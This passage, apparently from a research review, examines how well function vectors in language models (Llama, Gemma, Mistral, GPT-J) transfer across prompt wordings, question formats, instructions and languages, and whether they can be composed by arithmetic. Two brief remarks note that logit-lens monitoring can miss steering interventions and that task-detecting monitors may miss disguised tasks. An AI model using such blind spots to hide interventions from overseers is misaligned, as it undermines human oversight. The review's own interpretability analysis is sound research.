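The model's own ability also limits the vector. For naming the category of a thing, same-template accuracy is 8.5 per cent in base Llama and 90.2 per cent in base Gemma, close to the 9 and 92 per cent that the models reach with five demonstrations. Some of these baselines are odd, though. Base Mistral names only 18 per cent of capitals after five demonstrations, which seems too low to reflect what it knows, so the prompt format or the scoring may be at fault.

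### Which wordings work

Nadaf also found that vectors transfer no better within a style, for example from one question to another, than between styles, for example from a question to code. In Llama's base version, the averages are 42.4 per cent within styles and 43.8 per cent between them. In all six models, the difference is at most about three points and not close to statistically significant (p > 0.30). He concludes that the vector contains an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style. A small effect would be hard to detect in averages over such different tasks, but there is no sign of one in these results.

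Style is only a rough measure of wording, and individual phrases matter a great deal. In base Llama, the vector from "The capital of *x* is" reaches 86 per cent in its own template, while the vector from "*x*'s capital city is" reaches 22 per cent, though both are ordinary phrases. The antonym vector reaches 92 per cent with "Given the word *x*, the antonym is" and 10 per cent with "*x* has the opposite meaning of". For upper case, the range is 0 to 90 per cent.

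In four tasks (antonyms, capitals, plurals and upper case), the weakest template is the one that opens with the query word. This may be because the model processes the query before anything has indicated what to do with it. But the first-letter task also has such a template, "*x* starts with the letter", which does about as well as the others, so this explanation may be wrong.

Steering vectors for other purposes can also depend on wording. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) raises the possibility that a steering vector works only when the prompt template has incidental features that favour it, unrelated to the concept the vector is supposed to represent. If this were partly true of function vectors, we would expect large differences between near-synonymous templates.

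Nadaf attributes the drop in English-to-Spanish to a few source templates that yield weak vectors, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because those templates have the same weight in the same-template and cross-template averages and so lower both. The gap of nearly 18 points between the averages must come from vectors working less well on other templates than on their own, or from the way he chose the settings.

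He reports results at the best layer and strength for each vector, which probably inflates all of them, since he tried well over a hundred combinations on 50 test prompts. With 50 prompts, a true accuracy of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best score from that many combinations will usually be partly luck. It is also unclear whether he measured transfer using the best setting for the source template or searched again for each pair of templates. Searching again would hide some of the accuracy lost by changing the wording, and could help explain why the plural vector scores higher in other templates than in its own.

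The search also weakens Nadaf's finding that steering almost never reduces a task's average accuracy below the model's baseline (0 to 1 per cent of cases). If the search includes late layers, where adding a vector has almost no effect, the best result can hardly fall far below the baseline, whatever the vector does at other layers. Nadaf notes that a good average can hide individual prompts on which the vector makes the answer worse.

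His six models come from only three families, he worked alone, and no one has independently replicated his results. *Steering off Course* covers 14 families, and it found that function vectors recovered most of the accuracy reached with five demonstrations in some models and almost none in others. Good transfer between wordings in Llama, Gemma and Mistral may not extend to models where function vectors barely work.

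### Predicting which vectors will transfer

Nadaf found that a vector's same-template accuracy strongly predicts its transfer accuracy, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 across the six models. If a vector fails in a new template, it was usually weak in its original template. Nadaf therefore attributes failed transfer to the source vector rather than to a mismatch between the two templates.

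Some of this correlation must come from the tasks. Plurals are easy in every template and synonyms are hard in every template, which would produce a correlation even if all the vectors for one task were equally good. But Nadaf also reports that knowing the task alone explains 40 to 58 per cent of the variance in transfer accuracy. Correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 correspond to 64 to 86 per cent, so the quality of the individual vector seems to matter as well. (The two calculations may not use exactly the same pairs.)

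Another natural predictor is how similar two vectors are. If the vector from a question and the vector from a code-like template point in nearly the same direction, one might expect either to work in place of the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. To test it, Nadaf fitted a regression that predicts the accuracy of each transfer from the task and the similarity:

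$$\text{transfer accuracy} = \beta_{\text{task}} + \gamma\cos(u,v) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_{\text{task}}$ is a separate constant for each task, $\gamma$ is the weight on similarity and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Adding the similarity term raises the explained variance by at most 1.1 percentage points in any model, and by less than 0.1 points in Gemma's base version.

The regression has one $\gamma$ for all tasks, so it would miss a relation between similarity and transfer that is positive in some tasks and negative in others. There are some signs of this, since the correlation is +0.59 for the colours of objects in instruction-tuned Mistral and −0.35 for first letters in base Llama. But similarity would still be a poor guide to transfer on a new task, because the direction of the relation would be unknown without testing.

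Even among pairs of vectors with a similarity above 0.80, the share of transfers with an accuracy below 40 per cent ranges from 35 per cent in instruction-tuned Gemma to 78 per cent in base Mistral. The eight vectors for spelling words backwards resemble each other more than those of any other task, with a single direction accounting for 80 per cent of their variance on average, but they barely work in most of the models.

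#### Why an earlier study found a negative correlation

Before the preprint, Nadaf described a smaller experiment in a post that the moderators of the online forum LessWrong rejected. It covered 2,688 transfers in each of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with eight templates and three tasks (antonyms, capitalisation and reversing sentiment). In the base version, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572. Taken at face value, the more alike two vectors were, the worse one tended to work in place of the other.

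Nadaf explains in the same post that two of the three tasks had no working vector. Same-template accuracy was 57.3 per cent for antonyms, 0 for capitalisation and 2.1 per cent for reversing sentiment. The vectors for the two failing tasks were very similar across templates. He suspects that they contained mostly traces of the prompts' layout, which changes less between templates than the content of a working vector does.

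A plot of all the transfers therefore has one cluster of failed vectors, with high similarity and almost no accuracy, and another of antonym vectors, with lower similarity and moderate accuracy. Of the 438 transfers with high similarity and low accuracy, 428 came from the two tasks whose vectors never worked. A straight line fitted to both clusters slopes downwards, but this does not show whether similarity helps within a task. The correlations within tasks were −0.152 for antonyms, −0.099 for capitalisation and +0.253 for reversing sentiment. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data weakens, disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

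With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation in the same model fell to +0.013, and it ranged from −0.199 to +0.126 across all six models. Nine of the tasks now pass the 10 per cent threshold in base Llama, so the failures no longer form a large block at one end of the plot. The two remaining negative correlations, both in Mistral, also seem to result from mixing easy and hard tasks.

Upper case is one of the tasks whose results changed most. Its vector scored 0 per cent in the post and 41.3 per cent in the preprint, on the same model but with new templates. Nadaf had argued that the vector scored zero because operations on letters may not fit into a single direction in the model's activations, and before running the larger study he predicted an accuracy of at most 5 per cent. The change suggests that a vector's failure in one set of templates is weak evidence that the task has no vector.

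In the post, Nadaf recommends analysing transfer only for tasks with same-template accuracy above 50 per cent, whereas the preprint uses a threshold of 10 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold would leave only five of the 12 tasks in base Llama (antonyms, capitals, Spanish, past tenses and plurals). Of these, Spanish and past tenses lose the most accuracy in other templates.

#### Why similarity is a poor guide

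*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a more general reason to distrust similarity, arguing that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model. Some directions have no effect on the layers after the point of injection, so adding a component in one of them can greatly lower a vector's cosine similarity with the original without changing what the model writes. Experiments on five traits in two model families fit this account. Vectors from entirely different extraction methods had equivalent effects despite pointing in different directions.

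That work concerns traits, not tasks such as translation, but the argument would also apply to function vectors. It explains how two dissimilar vectors can both work. It also seems possible for only one of two almost identical vectors to work, because they can differ in the one small component that the later layers use. Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same task can be nearly orthogonal when the question format changes.

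### Judging a vector by inspection

If similarity doesn't help identify a good vector, looking inside the model might. Nadaf tested this with the logit lens, which passes the residual stream after an intermediate layer directly to the output step, as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. He expected the lens to show that, in some cases where steering failed, the model had the answer but the vector had not brought it out.

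He applied the lens to zero-shot prompts without a vector for all 72 combinations of task and model. An answer counted as readable if its first token was among the lens's top ten for more than 10 per cent of prompts at any layer, and a task counted as steerable if a vector reached more than 10 per cent accuracy. The task was both readable and steerable in 58 combinations and neither in one. In three, all in Mistral, it was readable but not steerable, and in the other ten it was steerable but not readable. The largest gap for capitals was in base Llama, where a vector injected at layer 4 reached 88.0 per cent accuracy, while the lens found the right answer in no more than 5.6 per cent of cases.

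Nadaf concludes that a function vector does not contain the answer but acts as an instruction that later layers carry out. This fits what Todd and colleagues inferred from the loss of effect in late layers, but the gap between 88.0 and 5.6 per cent is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The lens was applied to the model without the vector, without which Llama names the capital in only 8 per cent of cases. The 5.6 per cent comes from layer 32, the last in the model, where the lens performs the same calculation as the output step, so it is close to a second measurement of that low baseline. The 88.0 per cent is also the result for the best template, and the average over templates is 66.5 per cent.

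Nadaf also applied the lens after injecting the vector, which is a stronger test. For capitals in base Llama, the answer was still readable in at most 7.8 per cent of cases at any later layer. This seems inconsistent with the vector's 88 per cent success rate, since the last layer has to produce the answer. Differences in scoring probably explain at least some of the gap. The steering test accepts an answer anywhere in the first five tokens the model writes, while the lens test checks only the first token. The lens test may also check for the wrong version of that token, because tokenisers treat "Paris" with and without a leading space as different tokens.

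More powerful decoders close part of the gap. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the model's states, and a control network on randomly reassigned answers. If the control did nearly as well, he concluded that the first network had only learned which answers are common. By this standard, the first network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, including capitals in base Llama. Three of the other five cases involve the colours of objects, with so few possible answers that the control did at least as well as the first network.

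Nadaf's counts are inconsistent, with ten steerable but unreadable cases in one table and 14 in another, apparently in part because the tables treat the sentiment task differently. He counts category naming in base Llama as steerable because its best template reaches 40 per cent accuracy, although its average of 8.5 per cent is below his own threshold. He also claims that steering does at least as well as the lens for every task in every model, but in his results for base Llama the lens scores 100 per cent on reversing sentiment and the vector 14 per cent. (The lens score for that task measures only whether the state leans towards the right polarity, which is much easier than writing the reversed phrase.) The broad finding that some vectors work where the lens shows nothing probably holds despite these problems, but the figure of ten cases out of 72 is not very reliable.

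Decoding a vector directly into tokens sometimes gives a sensible list, as it did for the country-to-capital vector in GPT-J. But in Nadaf's models, vectors with an accuracy above 90 per cent decode to fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average only 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens match any correct answer for the task. Using the decoded tokens as a quality check would mean discarding vectors that work, so Nadaf recommends measuring a vector's same-template accuracy before deploying it. His results may differ from the GPT-J result because he takes his vectors from earlier layers and by a different method.

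Inspecting a model with the lens is also an unreliable way to detect steering. In instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for the colours of objects raises the share of prompts on which the lens shows the right colour from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent, so the intervention is easy to see. In base Llama, the vectors for capitals and first letters change the output but leave almost no trace in the lens. Nadaf warns that safety monitoring based on such tools may miss these interventions entirely.

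## Moving a vector across question formats, instructions and languages

Nadaf's eight templates for each task differ in wording but require the same answer. For example, the answer for the capital of France is "Paris" whether the prompt is a question or a piece of code. Other changes to a prompt go further. A multiple-choice question requires a letter instead of a word, an instruction describes the task instead of demonstrating it, and a prompt in another language changes the words of the question, the answer or both. Researchers tested function vectors against each of these changes in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict with one another and with Nadaf's.

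### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations between words, which they call concepts: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plural. They wrote prompts for each concept in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. The open-ended prompts contain five demonstrations and the multiple-choice prompts contain three. For example, the multiple-choice options for the antonym of "spherical" are (a) "unconstitutional", (b) "flat", (c) "demand" and (d) "healthy", and the correct response is (b). They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

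For each of 1,050 prompts, Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the attention heads with the highest causal effect and compared the resulting function vectors by cosine similarity. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question were very similar whatever the relation, with an average similarity of 0.90, while the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for a single relation were nearly orthogonal. This is nearly the reverse of what would happen if a function vector represented only the relation, because antonym vectors would then resemble one another in every format and differ from plural vectors.

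The vectors still grouped by format when the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with the word itself, so the answer letters do not explain the grouping. However, these vectors use far fewer attention heads than the original ones. They use five heads in Llama 3.1 70B and one in the 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Todd and colleagues summed 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. Summing more heads might give somewhat different results.

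### Concept vectors

To look for a representation of the relation that does not depend on format, Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads again by a different rule. The method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. They record the output of one head at the last token of every prompt and compute the cosine similarity between each pair of prompts. They then mark each pair with a 1 if both prompts show the same relation, in whatever format, and with a 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

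$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\cos(a_{\ell j}(p_i),\, a_{\ell j}(p_k)),\; \mathbb{1}[p_i \text{ and } p_k \text{ show the same relation}]\big)$$

An attention head scores highly if its outputs are similar for "hot → cold" in English, the same relation in French and a multiple-choice question about opposites, but different for plurals. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is a concept vector. A function vector is built the same way, but from different heads.

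The top heads in the two rankings are almost entirely different, though both sets lie in similar layers. In all four models, the two top-five lists share no heads, and the top-20 lists share zero to four. The rankings overlap more further down, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of the top 100 heads appear in both, compared with about ten expected by chance.

The rankings differ because they measure different properties. The causal effect of a head is how much the answer changes when a researcher changes the head's output. Invariance is how consistently the head's output tracks the relation when the format changes. A head can hold reliable information about the task that the later layers barely use.

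Concept vectors do have some effect on a model's output, as a steering experiment showed. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without steering, the model tends to translate the query. They added a vector for the earlier relation at the last token, at a strength of 10 or 15 depending on the model, and measured how much the probability of the correct English answer rose. The table shows an example from Llama 3.1 70B in which the earlier relation is antonyms and the query is "salty". Before steering, the model gives the start of the French "salé" a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent.

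| Prompts the vector came from | Largest rise with the function vector | Largest rise with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31 and "dou" +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet, so the French vector carried over both the antonym task and the language of its demonstrations. The multiple-choice vector mostly makes the model start a bracketed letter.

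Averaged over all relations, concept vectors did less well than in this example. When the vector and the test prompt shared an open-ended English format, function vectors raised the probability of the right answer more than concept vectors did. Otherwise, function vectors often lost much of their effect, especially if they came from multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Concept vectors also changed the whole distribution over next words more consistently across formats.

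When the demonstrations were in Spanish, a concept vector taken from English prompts made the model more likely to answer "vivo" (alive) with its Spanish antonym, "muerto", rather than an English word. The vector seems to strengthen the task and leave the language to the surrounding prompt.

Concept vectors do almost nothing on zero-shot prompts. They appear able to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains, but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads may detect the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the invariant heads belong to a backup mechanism. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

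Whether the method works also depends on the relation. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) had earlier found invariant vectors for verbal relations such as antonyms but not for "previous" and "next".

### Direction, effect and source

Two vectors for the same task can point in the same direction, have the same effect on the model, or come from the same heads, and any one of these can hold without the others. Near-orthogonality alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents the task in two unrelated ways.

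Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers. The first represents "give the antonym", the second represents an open-ended layout and the third a multiple-choice layout. The later layers produce an antonym whenever the first number rises by at least 1. Let $u$ be a vector from open-ended antonym prompts and $v$ one from multiple-choice antonym prompts:

$$u = (1, 5, 0), \qquad v = (1, 0, 5), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 5}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{26}} = \frac{1}{26} \approx 0.04$$

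These two vectors are nearly orthogonal, and both trigger the task. A third vector, $w = (0, 5, 0)$, comes from open-ended prompts for another task. Its cosine similarity to $u$ is 0.98, but it doesn't produce antonyms. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest components, which here represent the layout.

The example also explains the opening bracket. If the third number makes a bracket more likely, adding $v$ both triggers the antonym task and pushes the model towards a bracket. Multiplying $v$ by 10 gives $(10, 0, 50)$, so the push towards the bracket exceeds the push towards the task by 40 units instead of 4. On a real prompt, the model may then output a bracket instead of the antonym.

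In the example, the two vectors share a small component. Opiełka and colleagues reason that an abstract task representation should make the vectors from different formats similar. Because they don't find this similarity, they conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". However, nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a small component, which this test could miss. The vectors could also share nothing and still induce the same behaviour, because the later layers are non-linear and could respond in the same way to two unrelated directions. In work that Nadaf cites, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induce one behaviour, which suggests that a model has many such directions.

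Opiełka and colleagues found that the same heads output different vectors in different formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads rank among the ten with the highest causal effect in each of the three formats. Yet when the researchers built vectors from these three heads alone, the vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

They also tested the effect directly by averaging a head's output over prompts in one format and inserting it into a corrupted prompt in another. Open-ended French outputs raised the probability of the right English answer by up to 0.41, and multiple-choice outputs raised it by up to 0.23. So multiple-choice outputs can restore an open-ended task even though the two formats' vectors point in very different directions. But inserting open-ended English outputs into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the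 right answer by at most 0.02. The measure may account for some of this gap, since a model choosing among four letters can often guess. Even so, a vector extracted from word pairs will probably do little to steer a model on a multiple-choice exam.

For every combination of formats, the strongest heads included between one and four of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. The causal heads are therefore partly shared across formats, but their outputs differ between formats.

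Two vectors with the same average effect may act differently on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors built from the same data with different kinds of prompt. Their cosine similarities range from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tend to succeed and fail on the same data sets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. Their effects on individual prompts agree much less, and the effects of the vector built from five-example prompts correlate negatively with those of several others.

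### Instructions instead of demonstrations

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extract a function vector from an instruction, such as a request for an antonym, and compared it with the usual vector extracted from demonstrations, such as ten pairs of opposites. They used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and 12 models with up to 8 billion parameters, concentrating on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

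They showed a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, some examples of each task and had it write instructions. For antonyms it wrote "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". They kept the five instructions on which the smaller model did best and averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts, each with an instruction and a query.

Ranking the heads also requires prompts that do not convey the task. With demonstrations, researchers shuffle the answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text of about the same length and probability: strings of unrelated tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles such as "The adult cattle egret", and instructions for other tasks. They inserted each head's average output and measured how much this restored the right answer. The three kinds of text led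 to similar rankings, so the researchers averaged the scores and summed the average outputs of the top 20 heads.

Adding instruction vectors to zero-shot prompts a third of the way through the model raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 in the best models. The instructions themselves give more than 80 per cent in these models, so the vectors recover much of their effect but not all of it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, apparently because a third of the way through is the wrong depth for injecting the vector in that model. Instruction vectors did poorly on shuffled-label prompts, where demonstration vectors do best.

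Instruction and demonstration vectors each use 20 heads. They share seven of these in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and the tuned versions. Two random sets would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is larger than chance, but most of the heads are specific to one way of presenting the task. In the four main models, the average effect of the top 20 demonstration heads is 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 instruction heads, which suggests that the model spreads a task over more heads when it reads an instruction.

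Adding the instruction vector and the example vector at the same layer worked better than adding either alone in every main model except base Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this benefit comes from the stronger intervention, rather than from complementary information in the two vectors. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice as a control, it did about as well in some models and tests. They leave open how much of the benefit this explains. How far their result supports the common advice to combine instructions with examples depends on how much the two vectors differ in content.

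Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using either demonstrations or instructions to choose the heads and the other kind of prompt to get those heads' average outputs. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually by less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than the other way round. They infer that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability, and that following instructions relies on heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations.

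Their causal scores can also be read as showing that demonstration heads carry over better than instruction heads. Instruction heads have a larger effect on demonstration prompts than demonstration heads have on instruction prompts, but the top demonstration heads also have much larger effects on demonstration prompts than the top instruction heads have on instruction prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, instruction heads achieve about a fifth of the effect of the best heads on demonstration prompts, whereas demonstration heads achieve about half of the effect of the best heads on instruction prompts. Demonstration heads also carry over better by this measure in the other three main models.

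Instruction vectors depend on how a model was trained. In OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, the vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, but hardly at all after the final reinforcement-learning stage. Vectors from a tuned model can also work in its base model. In three model families, adding the tuned model's instruction vector raised the base model's accuracy almost to the tuned model's level, though in the Llama 3.2 models it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. The base models in those three families can evidently use the vector, even though they do not form one as good themselves when they read an instruction.

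Davidson and colleagues caution that they tested only one method, on simple tasks, and that failing to find a common representation does not prove that none exists. They still suggest that if a monitoring tool recognises a task by the internal pattern that demonstrations produce, it might miss the task when a user states it as an instruction or disguises it.

### Languages

Function vectors seem to transfer more easily across languages than across question formats. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs and tested whether each vector also helps with translation into other languages. They used three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, and 120 English words with translations into ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

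Laiyk and colleagues measured not accuracy but the rank of the correct translation's first token among all possible next tokens, with and without the vector. In all three models, a vector from a single language pair also moved the correct token up the ranking in other target languages, most strongly in the middle layers. The gains were largest in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct token ranked lowest without the vector.

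A better rank is a weak form of success, because a token that climbs from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large gain even though, as Laiyk and colleagues point out, the model will still never write it. The tokens that gained the most probability are more informative. For "password" in Gemma, the biggest gain went to "parola", which the researchers label as Italian, ahead of French, Spanish and Russian words, although none of the three vectors came from Italian prompts. For other words, such as "spoon", the English word itself or a near-synonym was among the tokens that gained most. These results would fit either a vector that represents translation or one that makes the query's meaning more prominent in any language.

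The heads are more alike here than with instructions. Of the top ten heads for each translation direction, all directions share eight in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Laiyk and colleagues also subtracted the part of the residual stream activations that lies along the vector. Translation into the other languages got worse as well, while accuracy on eleven general benchmarks changed by no more than three points. The model evidently uses the vector's direction to translate and needs it much less for other tasks.

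This seems to conflict with Todd and colleagues' French vector, which made GPT-J continue in French, not in a mixture of languages. Both results could hold if a translation vector contains a large component for "translate out of English" and a smaller one for the particular language. Opiełka and colleagues have evidence for the large component. In their two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The test prompts contained French demonstrations, so the vectors may have only pushed the model towards a foreign language in general, with the prompt determining which one.

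In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a task in which only the input changes language. The model reads a sentence in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and names the emotions in it, choosing from a list in the prompt. Xue and colleagues built one vector per language from prompts with five demonstrations and added each to zero-shot prompts in all five languages. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B as macro-F1 scores in per cent, which account for both missed and false detections and are averaged over the emotions.

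| Language of the sentences | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 50.5 to 54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 41.3 to 44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.3 to 44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 60.3 to 62.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 70.7 to 72.4 |

A vector from another language works about as well as one from the same language, and in German the English vector does better than the German one. The pattern also holds in a harder test, where Xue and colleagues added irrelevant labels, such as colours and nations, to the list. Without a vector, Qwen3 scored 0.6 on the English sentences and 0 on the Chinese ones. Vectors raised these scores to as much as 50.2 and 42.7.

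It is less clear what the vectors transfer. A score of zero on a list that includes the right answers suggests that the model was not replying with emotions at all, and Xue and colleagues scored only its first token. A vector that only made the model reply at once with an emotion from the list would raise the score in every language, even if it carried little information about how to recognise fear or disgust. The experiment also doesn't show whether different languages rely on different heads, because Xue and colleagues chose the heads once, on an unrelated task of picking a word from a list, and used them for every language.

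### Why rewording seems to matter so little

Nadaf found that his vectors lost little accuracy when he reworded the prompt, and Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same task can be nearly orthogonal to each other. These findings are compatible because Nadaf measured the vectors' effects, while Opiełka and colleagues compared their directions. Nadaf also found that a vector's direction was a very weak predictor of whether it would transfer. The two papers do disagree about why multiple-choice vectors differ in effect as well as direction.

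Part of the reason must be that all of Nadaf's templates call for the same word, so whatever a vector carries over from its source template rarely pushes the model towards a different kind of reply. A multiple-choice or French vector does push it towards one. When the French function vector makes the model say "sucré", the antonym task has transferred, but a test that looks for "sweet" counts this as a failure. Nadaf's lenient scoring also accepts replies that begin with a stray symbol, whereas Opiełka and colleagues measure the probability of the next token.

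How the vectors are built probably matters as well. Nadaf's vectors are differences between two averages from the same template, so anything the template contributes to both cancels out. Opiełka and colleagues add up head outputs and subtract nothing, so their vectors keep any format information in those outputs. In the three-number example, subtracting $w = (0, 5, 0)$ from $u = (1, 5, 0)$ leaves $(1, 0, 0)$, which represents only the task. If real vectors behave like this, subtracting the average multiple-choice vector from each multiple-choice vector would remove much of the difference between formats.

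Nadaf's templates include no multiple-choice questions, so his results cannot settle whether the model ties a task to its format. Extracting his kind of vector from multiple-choice prompts and testing it on open-ended ones would settle this. If the vector still pushed the model towards a bracket after the subtraction, that would be good evidence that the model does tie the task to its format, as Opiełka and colleagues believe.

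## Adding vectors to combine two tasks into one

Researchers have applied existing vectors unchanged to new wordings and languages, and have also tried combining them to make new vectors. If a model represents tasks as directions in the residual stream, adding and subtracting the vectors for simple tasks might produce a vector for a compound task. Researchers call this composition.

Todd and colleagues tested it with lists of words. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can perform four related tasks:

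| | Copy the word | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for three of these tasks from prompts with demonstrations in the usual way: First-Copy (Italy), First-Capital (Rome) and Last-Copy (France). They then calculated a vector for the fourth task, Last-Capital:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

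Adding this vector to a zero-shot prompt that contains only the list should make the model answer "Paris", although none of the prompts used to compute the vector asked for the capital of the last country.

### The parallelogram assumption

Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital removes what the two tasks have in common and should leave the difference between copying a country and naming its capital. Adding that difference to Last-Copy should give Last-Capital. This works only if the difference is the same for the last item as for the first:

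$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} - v_{\text{Last-Copy}} = v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The four vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram. Researchers have long used the same arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

A small example shows why the subtraction is needed. Suppose the residual stream has four numbers, which stand for "use the first item", "use the last item", "name the capital" and the layout of a list. First-Copy is then $(1, 0, 0, 5)$, First-Capital is $(1, 0, 1, 5)$ and Last-Copy is $(0, 1, 0, 5)$. Adding First-Capital and Last-Copy and subtracting First-Copy gives $(0, 1, 1, 5)$, which is Last-Capital. Without the subtraction, the sum is $(1, 1, 1, 10)$, which includes both "use the first item" and "use the last item" and doubles the layout number.

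Real vectors may not split so neatly. The vector for selecting item $s$ and applying operation $t$ can be written as

$$v_{s,t} = c + p_s + q_t + r_{s,t}$$

where $c$ is common to all four tasks, $p_s$ depends on the item, $q_t$ depends on the operation, and $r_{s,t}$ is whatever belongs to that particular combination. The arithmetic always gets $c$, $p_s$ and $q_t$ right, so the composed vector differs from the true one by a sum of four $r$ terms. If the model treats "the capital of the last country" as a task of its own, with a representation unlike those of its parts, then the $r$ terms are large and composition fails.

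### Results in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues applied the formula to eight operations on the last item of a list. For comparison, they extracted a vector directly from prompts that demonstrate the compound task. In this test they counted every query, including those the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations, so a vector can score higher than prompting. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent.

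| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Capitalise the word | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| English to French | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| First letter, capitalised | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Product to company | 35 | 30 | 41 |

The composed vector scores higher than the extracted one on seven of the eight operations, though the difference for plurals is within the margin of error. The exception is French, where the composed vector scores lower than both the extracted vector and prompting. It beats prompting on capitals, first letters and companies.

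For capitals, the composed vector scores 60 per cent, while the extracted vector it is supposed to approximate scores 15. If GPT-J's four vectors formed an exact parallelogram, the composed and extracted vectors would be identical and would score the same. The parallelogram is evidently inexact, and here the error happens to help. One possible reason is that GPT-J is poor at the compound task even with ten demonstrations, so its internal state on those prompts may represent the task badly. The three vectors used to build the composed one come from simpler tasks, which GPT-J probably identifies more reliably. The other operations don't clearly fit this explanation. GPT-J is even worse at antonyms of the last item, but there the composed vector gains only five points.

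Todd and colleagues do not report scores for the individual vectors they combine. With the First-Capital vector alone, GPT-J might sometimes answer "Paris", since France is the country nearest to the point where they add the vector. Part of the 60 per cent could therefore come from a single vector.

### Results in Llama 2

The pattern changes with the model. The next table gives the same three accuracies, in the same order, for two sizes of Llama 2.

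| Operation on the last item | 13B: demonstrations / extracted / composed | 70B: demonstrations / extracted / composed |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Capitalise the word | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Country to capital | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| English to French | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Past tense | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Plural | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
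| First letter, capitalised | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Product to company | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |

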